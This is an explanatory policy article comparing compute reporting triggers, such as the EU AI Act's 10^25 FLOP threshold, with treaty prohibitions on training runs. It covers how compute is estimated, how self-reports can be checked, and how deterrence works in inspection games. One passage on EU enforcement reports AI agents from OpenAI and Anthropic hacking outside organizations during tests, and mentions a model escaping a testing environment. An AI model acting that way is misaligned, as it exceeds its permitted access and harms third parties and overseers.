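# Verifying and enforcing compute limits: reporting triggers compared with training prohibitions

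## What are compute reporting triggers and compute prohibitions?

Compute reporting triggers and compute prohibitions are legal rules based on the amount of computation a developer uses to train an AI model. A reporting trigger requires any developer whose training run passes a set amount to notify an authority and accept further duties, but still allows the training. A prohibition forbids every run above a set amount. The European Union's AI Act contains a reporting trigger, while prohibitions have so far appeared mainly in proposals for international agreements. Both rules use the same unit and could even use the same threshold, but checking compliance with a prohibition is quite different from checking compliance with a reporting trigger.

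### Training, inference and the machines that do both

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. To train it, a computer runs data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's errors. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for fractions.

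FLOP, the total number of operations performed, is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the rate at which hardware performs them, and regulators use both. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has traveled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which at 312 trillion operations a second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

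Inference is running a finished model to produce outputs. A single answer takes far less computation than a training run, but a popular model gives so many answers that inference can eventually use more computation in total than training did. The same chips can do either job. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that roughly half of its compute that year went to inference and half to research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than to the final training runs that produced models, which are the runs thresholds are meant to cover. A building full of AI chips is therefore weak evidence that anyone is conducting a large training run there.

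An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip commonly used as a yardstick. AI chips (or accelerators) perform huge numbers of multiplications in parallel, and an H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format, or about 10^15. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. Operators install them by the thousand in data centers, which supply the electricity, the cooling and the fast connections that let many chips work on one model. In July 2024, the AI company xAI's cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, became the first to reach 100,000 H100s. By November 2026, the largest AI data center in the world was SpaceX's Colossus 2, also in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The company that trains a model often does not own the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud providers, so a rule about training and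 a rule about chips may apply to different firms.

### Counting a training run

The standard estimate of training compute needs four numbers:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

The third term is needed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier step to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts this term at 20% to 60% for language models in the usual case.

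A cluster of 10,000 H100s, each capable of 10^15 FLOP/s and running at 40% utilization, delivers 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second. It would pass 10^24 FLOP in under three days, 10^25 FLOP (the AI Act's trigger) in about 29 days, and 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days. Leading runs usually last two to four months, so few developers would wait 290 days. They would use more chips, and 100,000 would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. Utilization also matters, though less. With 10,000 chips, reaching 10^25 FLOP takes 58 days at 20% utilization and 19 days at 60%.

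A developer can also estimate training compute from the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter in use for every token (a word or fragment of a word), two when the data pass forward through the model and four when the corrections pass back. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A more careful calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Meta trained the model on 16,384 H100s, which at 40% utilization would need about 67 days to do 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a plausible length for the training run. The two methods can still differ by as much as a factor of two when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs.

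There is also some disagreement about which operations count toward the total. The AI Act's recitals include fine-tuning, which adjusts a model after its main training run, and even the generation of synthetic training data. In 2024, Heim and Koessler proposed counting only the main run, known as pre-training, because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the compute and other companies do it repeatedly on the same model. In 2025, Erben and colleagues observed that newer methods, such as self-play and training on other models' output, were making it harder to separate the main run from what follows. An authority can tolerate some vagueness if crossing the threshold only requires filing a notice, but if crossing it breaches a treaty, the parties will want the text to specify what counts.

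### What each rule requires of a developer

Regulators use training compute because they can measure it and estimate it in advance, because rules that apply only to large amounts of it exempt small developers who can't afford that much, and because it roughly tracks what a model can do. Algorithmic progress makes compute a less reliable guide to capability, since the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by about a factor of three each year, perhaps faster.

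A reporting trigger requires a developer to notify a regulator when a model passes a compute threshold. The AI Act is a typical example. A provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, and must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. These duties don't stop the training run. Heim and Koessler think a compute threshold can justify little more than this. They call it an "initial filter" for finding models that deserve a closer look, and argue that compute alone should generally not determine which safeguards a developer must adopt. They would allow precautionary measures based on compute, provided that regulators can lift them once they prove unnecessary.

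Under a prohibition, a developer may not carry out a training run above the compute limit, and no report or safeguard makes the run acceptable. Supporters of prohibitions and supporters of reporting triggers agree that compute is a crude measure of capability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, says it would prefer to limit capabilities directly. But nobody can know a model's capabilities until it has been trained, and MIRI thinks it may be too late to contain the model by then. A limit on FLOP can apply before training. The two camps disagree about which mistake they would rather make. If a harmless model crosses a reporting trigger, its developer has to do some paperwork and testing, whereas a prohibition would prevent the model from being trained at all.

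Licensing falls between reporting triggers and prohibitions. Under a reporting trigger, a developer that has filed its notice can carry on unless the authority objects, whereas a developer that needs a license must apply before training and wait for approval. In practice, licensing amounts to reporting with a delay if the authority approves every application, and to a compute ceiling if it approves none. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes a metered license in which a chip's user receives permission for a fixed amount of training or inference and must then ask again, so the licensor can turn a model off by withholding the next permission.

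### Both tiers in one draft treaty

A single instrument can contain more than one of these rules. The fullest example is the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written at MIRI for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. It divides training runs into three bands:

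- Above 10^24 FLOP, the parties ban training.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer may train only with prior approval and under monitoring.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, there is no oversight at all.

Before a training run in the middle band starts, the state concerned must report it to an international technical body and provide all of the training code, access to all of the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors at the facility representing the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors can refuse. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the technical body can request copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities. Scher and colleagues call the lower line the "Monitored Threshold", but the rule is effectively a licensing requirement, since no run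 in this band may begin without written approval.

The technical body may authorize exceptions, including some above the ceiling, for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The draft also sets a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which covers any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models already exceeded 10^24 FLOP, and developers had openly released the parameters of many of them. A treaty could forbid extensive further training of these models, although it could not recall the released copies.

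Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s must also sit in a declared facility, where inspectors can monitor it. Sixteen H100s, running at 50% utilization in a faster 8-bit number format, need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A single group small enough to stay outside the monitored facilities would therefore take impractically long to exceed the ceiling. This works only if the authorities can find the larger groups, and MIRI concedes that clusters near the 16-chip threshold are probably too small to monitor reliably.

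Other proposals set different thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements and found that four specify thresholds. Two are the plans by Scher and colleagues and by Aguirre. The other two are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a "Compute Pause Button" to prevent runs above an agreed size, and *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025). In the table, "regulated" means that the activity needs a license or is monitored.

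| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Training regulated above | Processing speed prohibited above | Processing speed regulated above | Form of regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given | none given | none given |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (post-training: 10^23) | 10^22 FLOP | none given | 16 H100s | monitoring, with prior approval of runs |
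| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (post-training: any change that increases capability) | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s | licensing |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s | licensing |

The ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand, and developers passed the lower ones long ago. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. That is 500 times the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues and half the ceiling that Miotti and Aguirre favor. Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so a developer may well have crossed 10^27 FLOP since then without announcing it.

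An H100 performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, so a speed limit of 10^17 FLOP/s equals about 100 H100s and one of 10^20 equals about 100,000. In *A Narrow Path*, the speed limit is a tighter constraint than the ceiling on total compute, because hardware running continuously at 10^19 FLOP/s would need more than three years to reach the 10^27 FLOP ceiling. Hardware running at Aguirre's limit would reach it in about four months, an ordinary length for a large training run, so the ceiling could still constrain training there.

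Three of the four proposals set a ceiling above a range in which training is legal but supervised, so a verifier would have to check compliance with both the reporting threshold and the ceiling. Erben and colleagues distinguish two ways to cheat on a reporting duty: a developer can understate the compute behind a model or fail to declare the model at all. A trigger gives the verifier a starting point, because most large developers will have filed a figure that someone can examine, but nobody files a figure for a run that breaks a ceiling. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an agreement that sets a ceiling has to cover all compute above the threshold, including any that its owner has hidden. Under a trigger, a verifier must know whether the declared figures are about right and whether any large developer is missing from the list. Under a ceiling, it must know whether any collection of chips,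 declared or undeclared, was used to train a single model with more than the permitted number of operations.

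## Why can a reporting trigger run on self-reporting, and where does that fail?

The AI Act's reporting trigger relies on the developer's own calculation of training compute. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can perform many different tasks) has "high-impact capabilities", and may therefore pose a systemic risk, once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Under *Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) must then notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". The notice must contain enough information to show that the model qualifies. In it, the provider may also argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission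 must also publish a list of the models in this class.

Article 53 also covers smaller models, requiring every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and provide it on request. Erben and colleagues point out that this documentation must include the FLOP used in training, the training time and the model's energy consumption. A developer that claims to have stopped at 9 × 10^24 FLOP must therefore still document its compute, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can ask to see the figure.

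State laws in the United States rely even more on developers to classify themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, and all of them must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law has no equivalent of the EU's two-week notice, so developers work out for themselves whether they are covered. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 with the same compute threshold. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the state has already opened a register for large developers, which will have 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large developers, which no earlier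 state law did, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Executive Order 14110 set a federal reporting trigger in the US from October 2023 until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Companies had to tell the government about ongoing or planned work on any model above 10^26 operations. According to Heim and Koessler, companies also had to report how they protected the model's parameters from theft and what they learned from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior. A separate clause required companies to report the existence and location of any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s. That clause applied to whoever had the hardware, even if they trained nothing on it. The government could therefore, in principle, have compared a list of large clusters with a list of large training runs, whereas the AI Act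 provides only a list of models.

### When a developer knows it will cross the threshold

The two-week notification period in Article 52 starts when the provider knows a model will meet the compute threshold, which may be well before the model exists. The Act's reasoning is that training takes a lot of planning and developers allocate the compute in advance (*Recital 112*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Erben and colleagues identify six points in that planning and ask what a developer knows at each.

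| Point in development | Usual timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | approximate number of parameters, most compute it could use |
| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | rough number of parameters, amount of training data |
| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | a tested design, with estimates from smaller runs |
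| Resource commitment | days to 2 weeks before | final configuration and the chips set aside for the run |
| Start of training | day 0 | first measurements of compute actually used |
| End of training | typically 2 to 6 months later | the final figure |

They favor the fourth point for the notice, when the developer has committed its chips but hasn't yet spent most of the money. The notice could state the number and type of chips, the expected utilization, the planned duration and the assumptions behind the estimate. They would ask for a fuller submission after training and another once the model is final.

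The study's timing rules allow a notice to arrive after training has begun. The table puts resource commitment at most two weeks before training, but the study's summary recommends a first notice three to four weeks before. If a developer becomes certain of a run ten days before it starts and takes the full two weeks to file, the notice arrives four days late. This does little harm under a reporting trigger, because the run is legal anyway and the regulator loses only some preparation time.

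Erben and colleagues worry more about developers that no longer train in separate runs. A company that keeps updating one model accumulates compute gradually, so there is no clear moment when it commits to passing the threshold. For such cases, they suggest that notice be due when the developer adopts a training plan that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period.

### Checking a declared figure

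A regulator that receives a compute figure can check it against a second calculation. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B makes a convenient example because Meta published the inputs for both. The model card, a short technical document released with the model, gives 30.84 million H100-hours of training. At 40% utilization, the hardware-based estimate is:

30.84 million chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4 = 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

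The parameter-based estimate was 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is six times 405 billion parameters times about 15.6 trillion tokens. The hardware-based estimate is about 16% higher, which is too small a difference to be a concern. If the regulator didn't know the utilization and had to try the whole usual range, the hardware-based estimate would run from 2.2 × 10^25 at 20% utilization to 6.6 × 10^25 at 60%. Both are within a factor of two of the parameter-based estimate, which is ordinary for these methods. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and report a typical difference of about 1.4 times. Frontier training compute grows by a factor of two in about six months, which is partly why Heim and Koessler think the exact method of measurement isn't critical.

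Suppose a developer with an identical run declares 1.5 trillion tokens to escape the trigger. The parameter-based estimate drops to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the threshold, but the estimate from chip-hours is still 4.4 × 10^25. The two estimates differ by a factor of twelve, and Erben and colleagues would count a factor of more than ten as evidence of non-compliance.

A more careful cheat could declare 3.9 trillion tokens, which would bring the parameter-based estimate to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. The two estimates would then differ by less than a factor of five, which is more than usual but not enough to count as evidence on the factor-of-ten test alone. The regulator would have to ask for the inputs, as Article 91 of the Act allows. It could also make a third estimate from electricity use. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 30.84 million chip-hours would use up to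 about 21.6 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone, and a developer that declared a quarter of those hours would have to explain the rest of the electricity.

Erben and colleagues want developers to submit both estimates. They prefer the hardware-based one as the main measure because it works for any training method and reveals less about a model's design. A company that rents out chips can also confirm part of it independently, whereas only the developer knows the number of training tokens.

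Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud already record which chips a customer used and for how long, for billing. If a customer had tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for two months, it probably conducted a large training run. Multiplying the chips' combined peak speed by the hours used and a plausible utilization rate gives an estimate of the customer's total compute. This is only an upper bound on any one run, since experiments and inference use the same chips. Data on traffic between chips would narrow the estimate.

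A developer could still spread its work over several cloud providers so that none of them sees the whole run. The records also lose much of their value when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company, as they do at Google. And it's unclear whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand the records. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary version in which a developer asks its cloud provider for them and submits them as proof.

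### Finding a developer that has filed nothing

If a developer never files a report, the regulator needs some other way to learn that a large model exists and who trained it.

Customer identification is the option with the clearest precedent. Banks must identify their customers to prevent money laundering, and a similar rule could require cloud providers to identify anyone who rents more than a set amount of compute. They might also record who owns the customer and how it says it will use the chips. A regulator could consult these records when it suspected a company of selling an undeclared model, or require cloud providers to report certain customers unprompted. Executive Order 14110 included a basic version of this scheme, directing American cloud providers to identify foreign customers training highly capable models and to report the training to the Secretary of Commerce.

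A company that owns its chips doesn't appear in a cloud provider's records, so Erben and colleagues also propose a map of large clusters. Some of the information would come from companies' own announcements, such as Meta's that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. Chip vendors could also disclose their large sales. Erben and colleagues mention satellite images and other intelligence too, but consider unilateral monitoring most suitable as a last resort against companies suspected of persistent fraud.

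Larger training runs tend to produce better models, so a regulator can also roughly estimate compute from a model's test scores and investigate any model that seems too good for its declared figure. This probably produces many false alarms, because developers can also improve a model after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and other such improvements can raise capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

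Employees know things that none of these methods would reveal. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches, and the AI Office has since opened a whistleblower tool. Anyone falsifying the records of a large run would have to change the token count, chip-hours and energy figures together, and quite a few engineers and accountants could notice.

### Why modest assurance can be enough

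These checks are weaker than, say, a financial audit. Heim and Koessler describe the threshold as an initial filter, and a reporting trigger used this way can tolerate weak checks if something later can correct the errors. Heim and Koessler give thresholds two functions, showing regulators where large risks might lie and making companies spend enough on understanding those risks. Measures that track danger more closely arrive too late to do the filtering, since capability tests need a finished model and user numbers exist only after release.

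The AI Act allows correction both when a harmless model is included and when a model is missed. A provider can contest the classification of a harmless model when it files. If a provider fails to file, the Commission can designate the model itself once it finds out. The Commission can also use criteria other than compute to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientists. The provider may ask for a reassessment after six months.

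Erben and colleagues give the same answer to the researcher Sara Hooker, who argued in 2024 that compute predicts capability less and less well and that small models often outperform larger ones. They accept much of the criticism, but say that the threshold needn't cover every efficient small model when the Commission can designate one directly. That seems right legally, but in practice the Commission has to notice the small model first, and the compute threshold won't help it do so.

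Self-reporting is also more workable because it covers few developers. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the number of companies building systemic-risk models at "a handful" and the cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP at tens of millions of euros. Companies that spend this much on compute keep careful accounts of it, so filing the figure takes little extra work. A provider that wants European customers for a leading model also has to show it to the public, and journalists, competitors and researchers will ask how it was made.

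A developer wouldn't gain much from a false report, because it is allowed to train the model either way and would save only the cost of the duties that follow. Many large developers already meet some of those duties, and the European Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed its voluntary code of practice on how to comply. A developer that lies also risks fines and exposure by a whistleblower, and the Commission would probably designate the model as subject to the duties anyway. A developer might still cheat if it had trained a model just above the threshold and couldn't afford the evaluations, but a regulator would be least concerned about missing a model like that.

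### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists powers to request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines. The Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first tool and keeps its formal powers for cases where these aren't enough.

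The AI Office quickly began using its powers to request information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) dates the first formal requests to August 24 and says providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, had found the AI Office very cooperative before then. On September 1 the Commission said it had sent requests to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Such requests come before any formal investigation.

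The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). Nemko Digital's fuller account, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), mentions measures to stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, outside evaluators' access, and monitoring after release. The Commission sent the copyright questions to more than 30 companies, but it sent the safety and security questions only to selected developers because it had already held close talks with some of the others.

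In October the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked outside organizations during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. By late November, the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

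The Commission barely needed a compute threshold to identify OpenAI and Anthropic. None of these accounts describes the Commission checking a declared compute figure or discovering an undeclared model. Perhaps every large developer has filed honestly, or perhaps nobody has looked closely.

### What the checks miss

Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing estimates can't detect fraud. The developer supplies every number, so a developer that lies consistently will pass. The hypothetical developer that falsely declared 1.5 trillion tokens was caught because its chip-hours didn't match. If it also declares 3 million chip-hours instead of 30.84 million, the hardware-based estimate falls to 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, against a parameter-based estimate of 3.6 × 10^24. The gap is 17%, almost the same as for the honest figures. To detect this kind of fraud, the authority or a third party it trusts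 would need access to the hardware.

For the EU, most of that hardware is abroad. Erben and colleagues put about 75% of data centers outside Europe, so cloud records and customer identification would require either European law to apply in other countries or those countries to cooperate. The share of AI compute outside Europe is probably even higher, because a count of data centers treats a small server hall and a 100,000-chip cluster alike. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* says that Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI compute.

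The Commission's own capacity is also limited. Agence Europe reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 people in the office worked on AI safety before the enforcement powers began. In 2026, the Commission adopted a regulation that sets out how it can appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. This should help it test models, but not find undeclared ones.

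A reporting trigger also can't rely on there being only a handful of developers for much longer. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, well below the Commission's figure of tens of millions, and the price of a given amount of compute falls by roughly a quarter each year. Their forecasts of how many models would pass 10^25 FLOP by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. They recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If the threshold stays where it is, more of the companies above it will be little known, and self-reporting gives the least assurance for those companies.

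Some of the AI Act's supporters already think it depends too much on trust. In November 2026, several civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders about the Act's enforcement. According to Uuk's summary, they complained that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for example on compute use.

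The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by independent scientists, notes that rules in the EU, the United States and China include self-reporting, but says this doesn't replace external oversight and verification. But it expects hardware that can verify a developer's claims to take a few years, and lists self-reporting among the techniques that could be used until then.

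One arrangement in the brief would add an outside check when a developer obtains compute. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and a cloud provider would confirm that the notice existed before granting access to a large amount of compute. Initially, this would apply only to large runs. The board considers the system technically feasible. It would catch a developer that rents chips and fails to file. The brief notes that developers could avoid hardware-based checks by renting in another jurisdiction, and they could avoid this check the same way unless cloud providers there applied the same rule. The check would also miss a company that trains on its own chips, because no cloud provider would be involved.

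## Why does a prohibition need more than declarations?

A regulator can check a declared compute figure against other records, but a state that accepts a compute limit has to show that nobody under its control has trained a model above it, on any chips. Records can't prove this, because the state could submit accurate records for 50 data centers and leave out a 51st.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, just as it can show that it has a nuclear weapon by detonating one. Showing that it lacks the capability takes a lot of evidence of different kinds. A state might account convincingly for one research team's work and still be unable to show that no other team exists.

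Inspectors in other fields usually start from declared sites, where they have specific claims to check, and look for gaps and inconsistencies in the declarations. If the forbidden activity needs something that exists in a known quantity, they can also work out how much is left for cheating by subtracting what they have accounted for. Suppose a country has a million H100s and inspectors can account for 99% of them. The other 10,000 could pass 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in under three days. If inspectors can account for 99.99%, the remaining 100 chips would need about 290 days. This method fails if the country also makes chips in secret, because the figure of a million is then too low.

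*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) designed its original safeguards around declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections. Governments then greatly strengthened the system, particularly by making suspect sites easier to inspect, and the stronger version has had no known major failure. Even under the older system, every hidden program was discovered or ended before it produced a weapon. But a large training run takes months, which leaves less time for a leak or a lucky discovery than the years a nuclear weapons program takes.

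### Four things to verify

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the verification of AI rules into four subgoals. They assume that companies and states declare their large computing clusters and what they use them for. The verifier must then establish that:

- declared uses are accurate, so that the developer really did the training it describes;
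- declared uses have the properties the rule requires, such as a total below a limit or a satisfactory safety test;
- known data centers have no large use that their owners left out of the declarations;
- no large data center, or scattered collection of chips under one owner's control, is missing from the declarations.

If all four are true, no large-scale use of AI compute can have broken the rule. A reporting trigger and a ceiling depend on them to different degrees.

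| Subgoal | Under a reporting trigger | Under a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Declared uses are accurate | Essential, though a rough figure will do | Essential, and close cases matter |
| Declared uses have the required properties | Essential for the duties that follow, such as evaluations | Essential, since every declared run must be below the limit or have an exemption |
| Known data centers have no unaccounted use | Useful for finding developers that haven't filed | Essential |
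| No hidden data centers exist | Useful, but the regulator can do without it | Essential |

A duty to report every large training run also covers unreported runs, so verifying a reporting trigger perfectly would require all four subgoals too. In practice, a regulator can leave the last two incomplete because it can classify a missed model later.

A state that intends to cheat will pick the route with the lowest risk of detection. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a verification system by its weakest subgoal. If inspectors would detect 95% of false declarations and 95% of undeclared runs in known data centers, but only 20% of hidden data centers, a careful cheat faces about a 20% risk of detection. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as thresholds drop. This search also gets less attention from engineers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually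 Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, proposes a check for undeclared work on a known cluster but does not cover hidden computers.

A state could also split a violation between a declared data center and a hidden site. With a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, it could do 6 × 10^23 FLOP of a run at each, and each part would fall below the ceiling. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as halving the threshold for each check. But many verification methods rely on random samples and approximate measurements, which may not distinguish a small violation from statistical noise. Their analysis covers only "large-scale" use, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Just 2,000 H100s running for two months at 40% utilization would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so a system built for that scale could miss runs well above the ceiling that Scher and colleagues want.

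The tools for reporting rules are also more developed than those for a prohibition. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms and found that cloud records, customer identification and similar tools are enough for domestic reporting rules. Most of these tools are already usable. Several of the mechanisms that a treaty would most need, such as chips that count their own operations, don't yet exist as working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread. The ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature, and secret government work may be further along.

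### How much detection is enough to deter cheating?

No verifier will detect every violation, but a state may still comply if the risk of detection is high enough. Economists and mathematicians study this problem as an inspection game. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes such a game as one in which an inspector with limited resources checks on someone who has an incentive to break the rules.

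Let p be the probability that the verifier detects a violation, G the cheat's gain if it escapes detection, and L its loss if it doesn't. A party that complies gets zero. A party that cheats can expect (1 − p)G − pL, so compliance pays when:

(1 − p)G ≤ pL, which rearranges to p ≥ G / (G + L)

The probability of detection, p, needed to deter a violation depends on the stakes. Suppose a firm would save 5 by evading a reporting duty and lose 15 in fines if the regulator found out. It will comply if p is at least 5/20, or 0.25. Now suppose a state would gain an advantage worth 100 by breaking a ceiling and face sanctions worth 20 if caught. It will comply only if p is at least 100/120, or about 0.83. To deter the state when p is 0.25, the other parties would have to threaten sanctions worth 300.

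The second case may be too pessimistic about states, because a state that breaks an agreement can also lose the agreement. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models two rival countries that both pause AI development. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause. A country that secretly resumes development gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond, but if the rival finds out in time, the rival resumes too and each gets 1.0. A country that cheats therefore stands to gain 0.7 or lose 1.5, and the formula gives a required probability of timely detection of 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration. Whether the required probability for a real government is closer to 0.32 or 0.83 depends mainly on how much it values the agreement and how far ahead it thinks a violation would put it.

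The formula also assumes that the verifier will keep inspecting. In the basic inspection game, described in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025), inspections cost money and the inspector decides each time whether to inspect. The equilibrium rate of violations then depends only on the inspector's costs and rewards, so a heavier penalty leads the inspector to visit less often but doesn't reduce violations. An inspector who can commit to a strategy in advance does better. *Recursive Inspection Games* reports that, under such a commitment, the inspected party obeys as long as the inspector has inspections left. A treaty that fixes the frequency of inspections could help provide this commitment.

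The formula also leaves out attitudes to risk. A government that fears falling permanently behind might cheat even when the odds should deter it. The formula treats cheating as a single decision, although states that expect to deal with each other for years have more to lose. And it takes G as fixed, but Baker points out that weak monitoring can make a state cheat first because it expects its rival to cheat.

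It also leaves out the danger of the training run itself, which may threaten everyone, including the state that conducts it. A chance of detection that deters a rational government may be too low to protect anyone from a reckless one. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of detection is enough for deterrence, but a country that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of success. Cutting that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, more than three times the most that either country would pay for in the example.

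### Finding the breach in time

A reporting trigger can still serve its purpose when a report is late, since a regulator can scrutinize a model six months after its developer should have declared it. A prohibition, however, is meant to stop the model from existing. Once training ends, the developer can copy the model's files. Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to show that nobody has copied a set of data, so destroying the known copy may achieve little.

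Late detection also makes deterrence much harder. The formula assumed that a cheat loses its gain when the verifier detects the violation. If detection comes too late for that, the cheat can expect G − pL, and deterrence requires p ≥ G/L. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* gives the same ratio, the gain divided by the punishment, as the equilibrium inspection rate. For the firm in the first example, the required probability rises from 0.25 to 0.33. For the state, it would be 100/20, or 5. Since a probability can't exceed 1, even certain detection wouldn't deter a state that could keep the advantage and accept the sanctions.

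According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the United States has considered an arms control treaty "effectively verifiable" if the country could detect militarily significant violations early enough to respond and offset the threat. For AI, this could leave very little time, since a cluster of 10,000 H100s can pass 10^24 FLOP between two weekly inspections. The verifier has longer to find a hidden site, because someone has to obtain the chips and build the facility first. But in a known data center that does legal work most of the time, the violation may last only as long as the training run.

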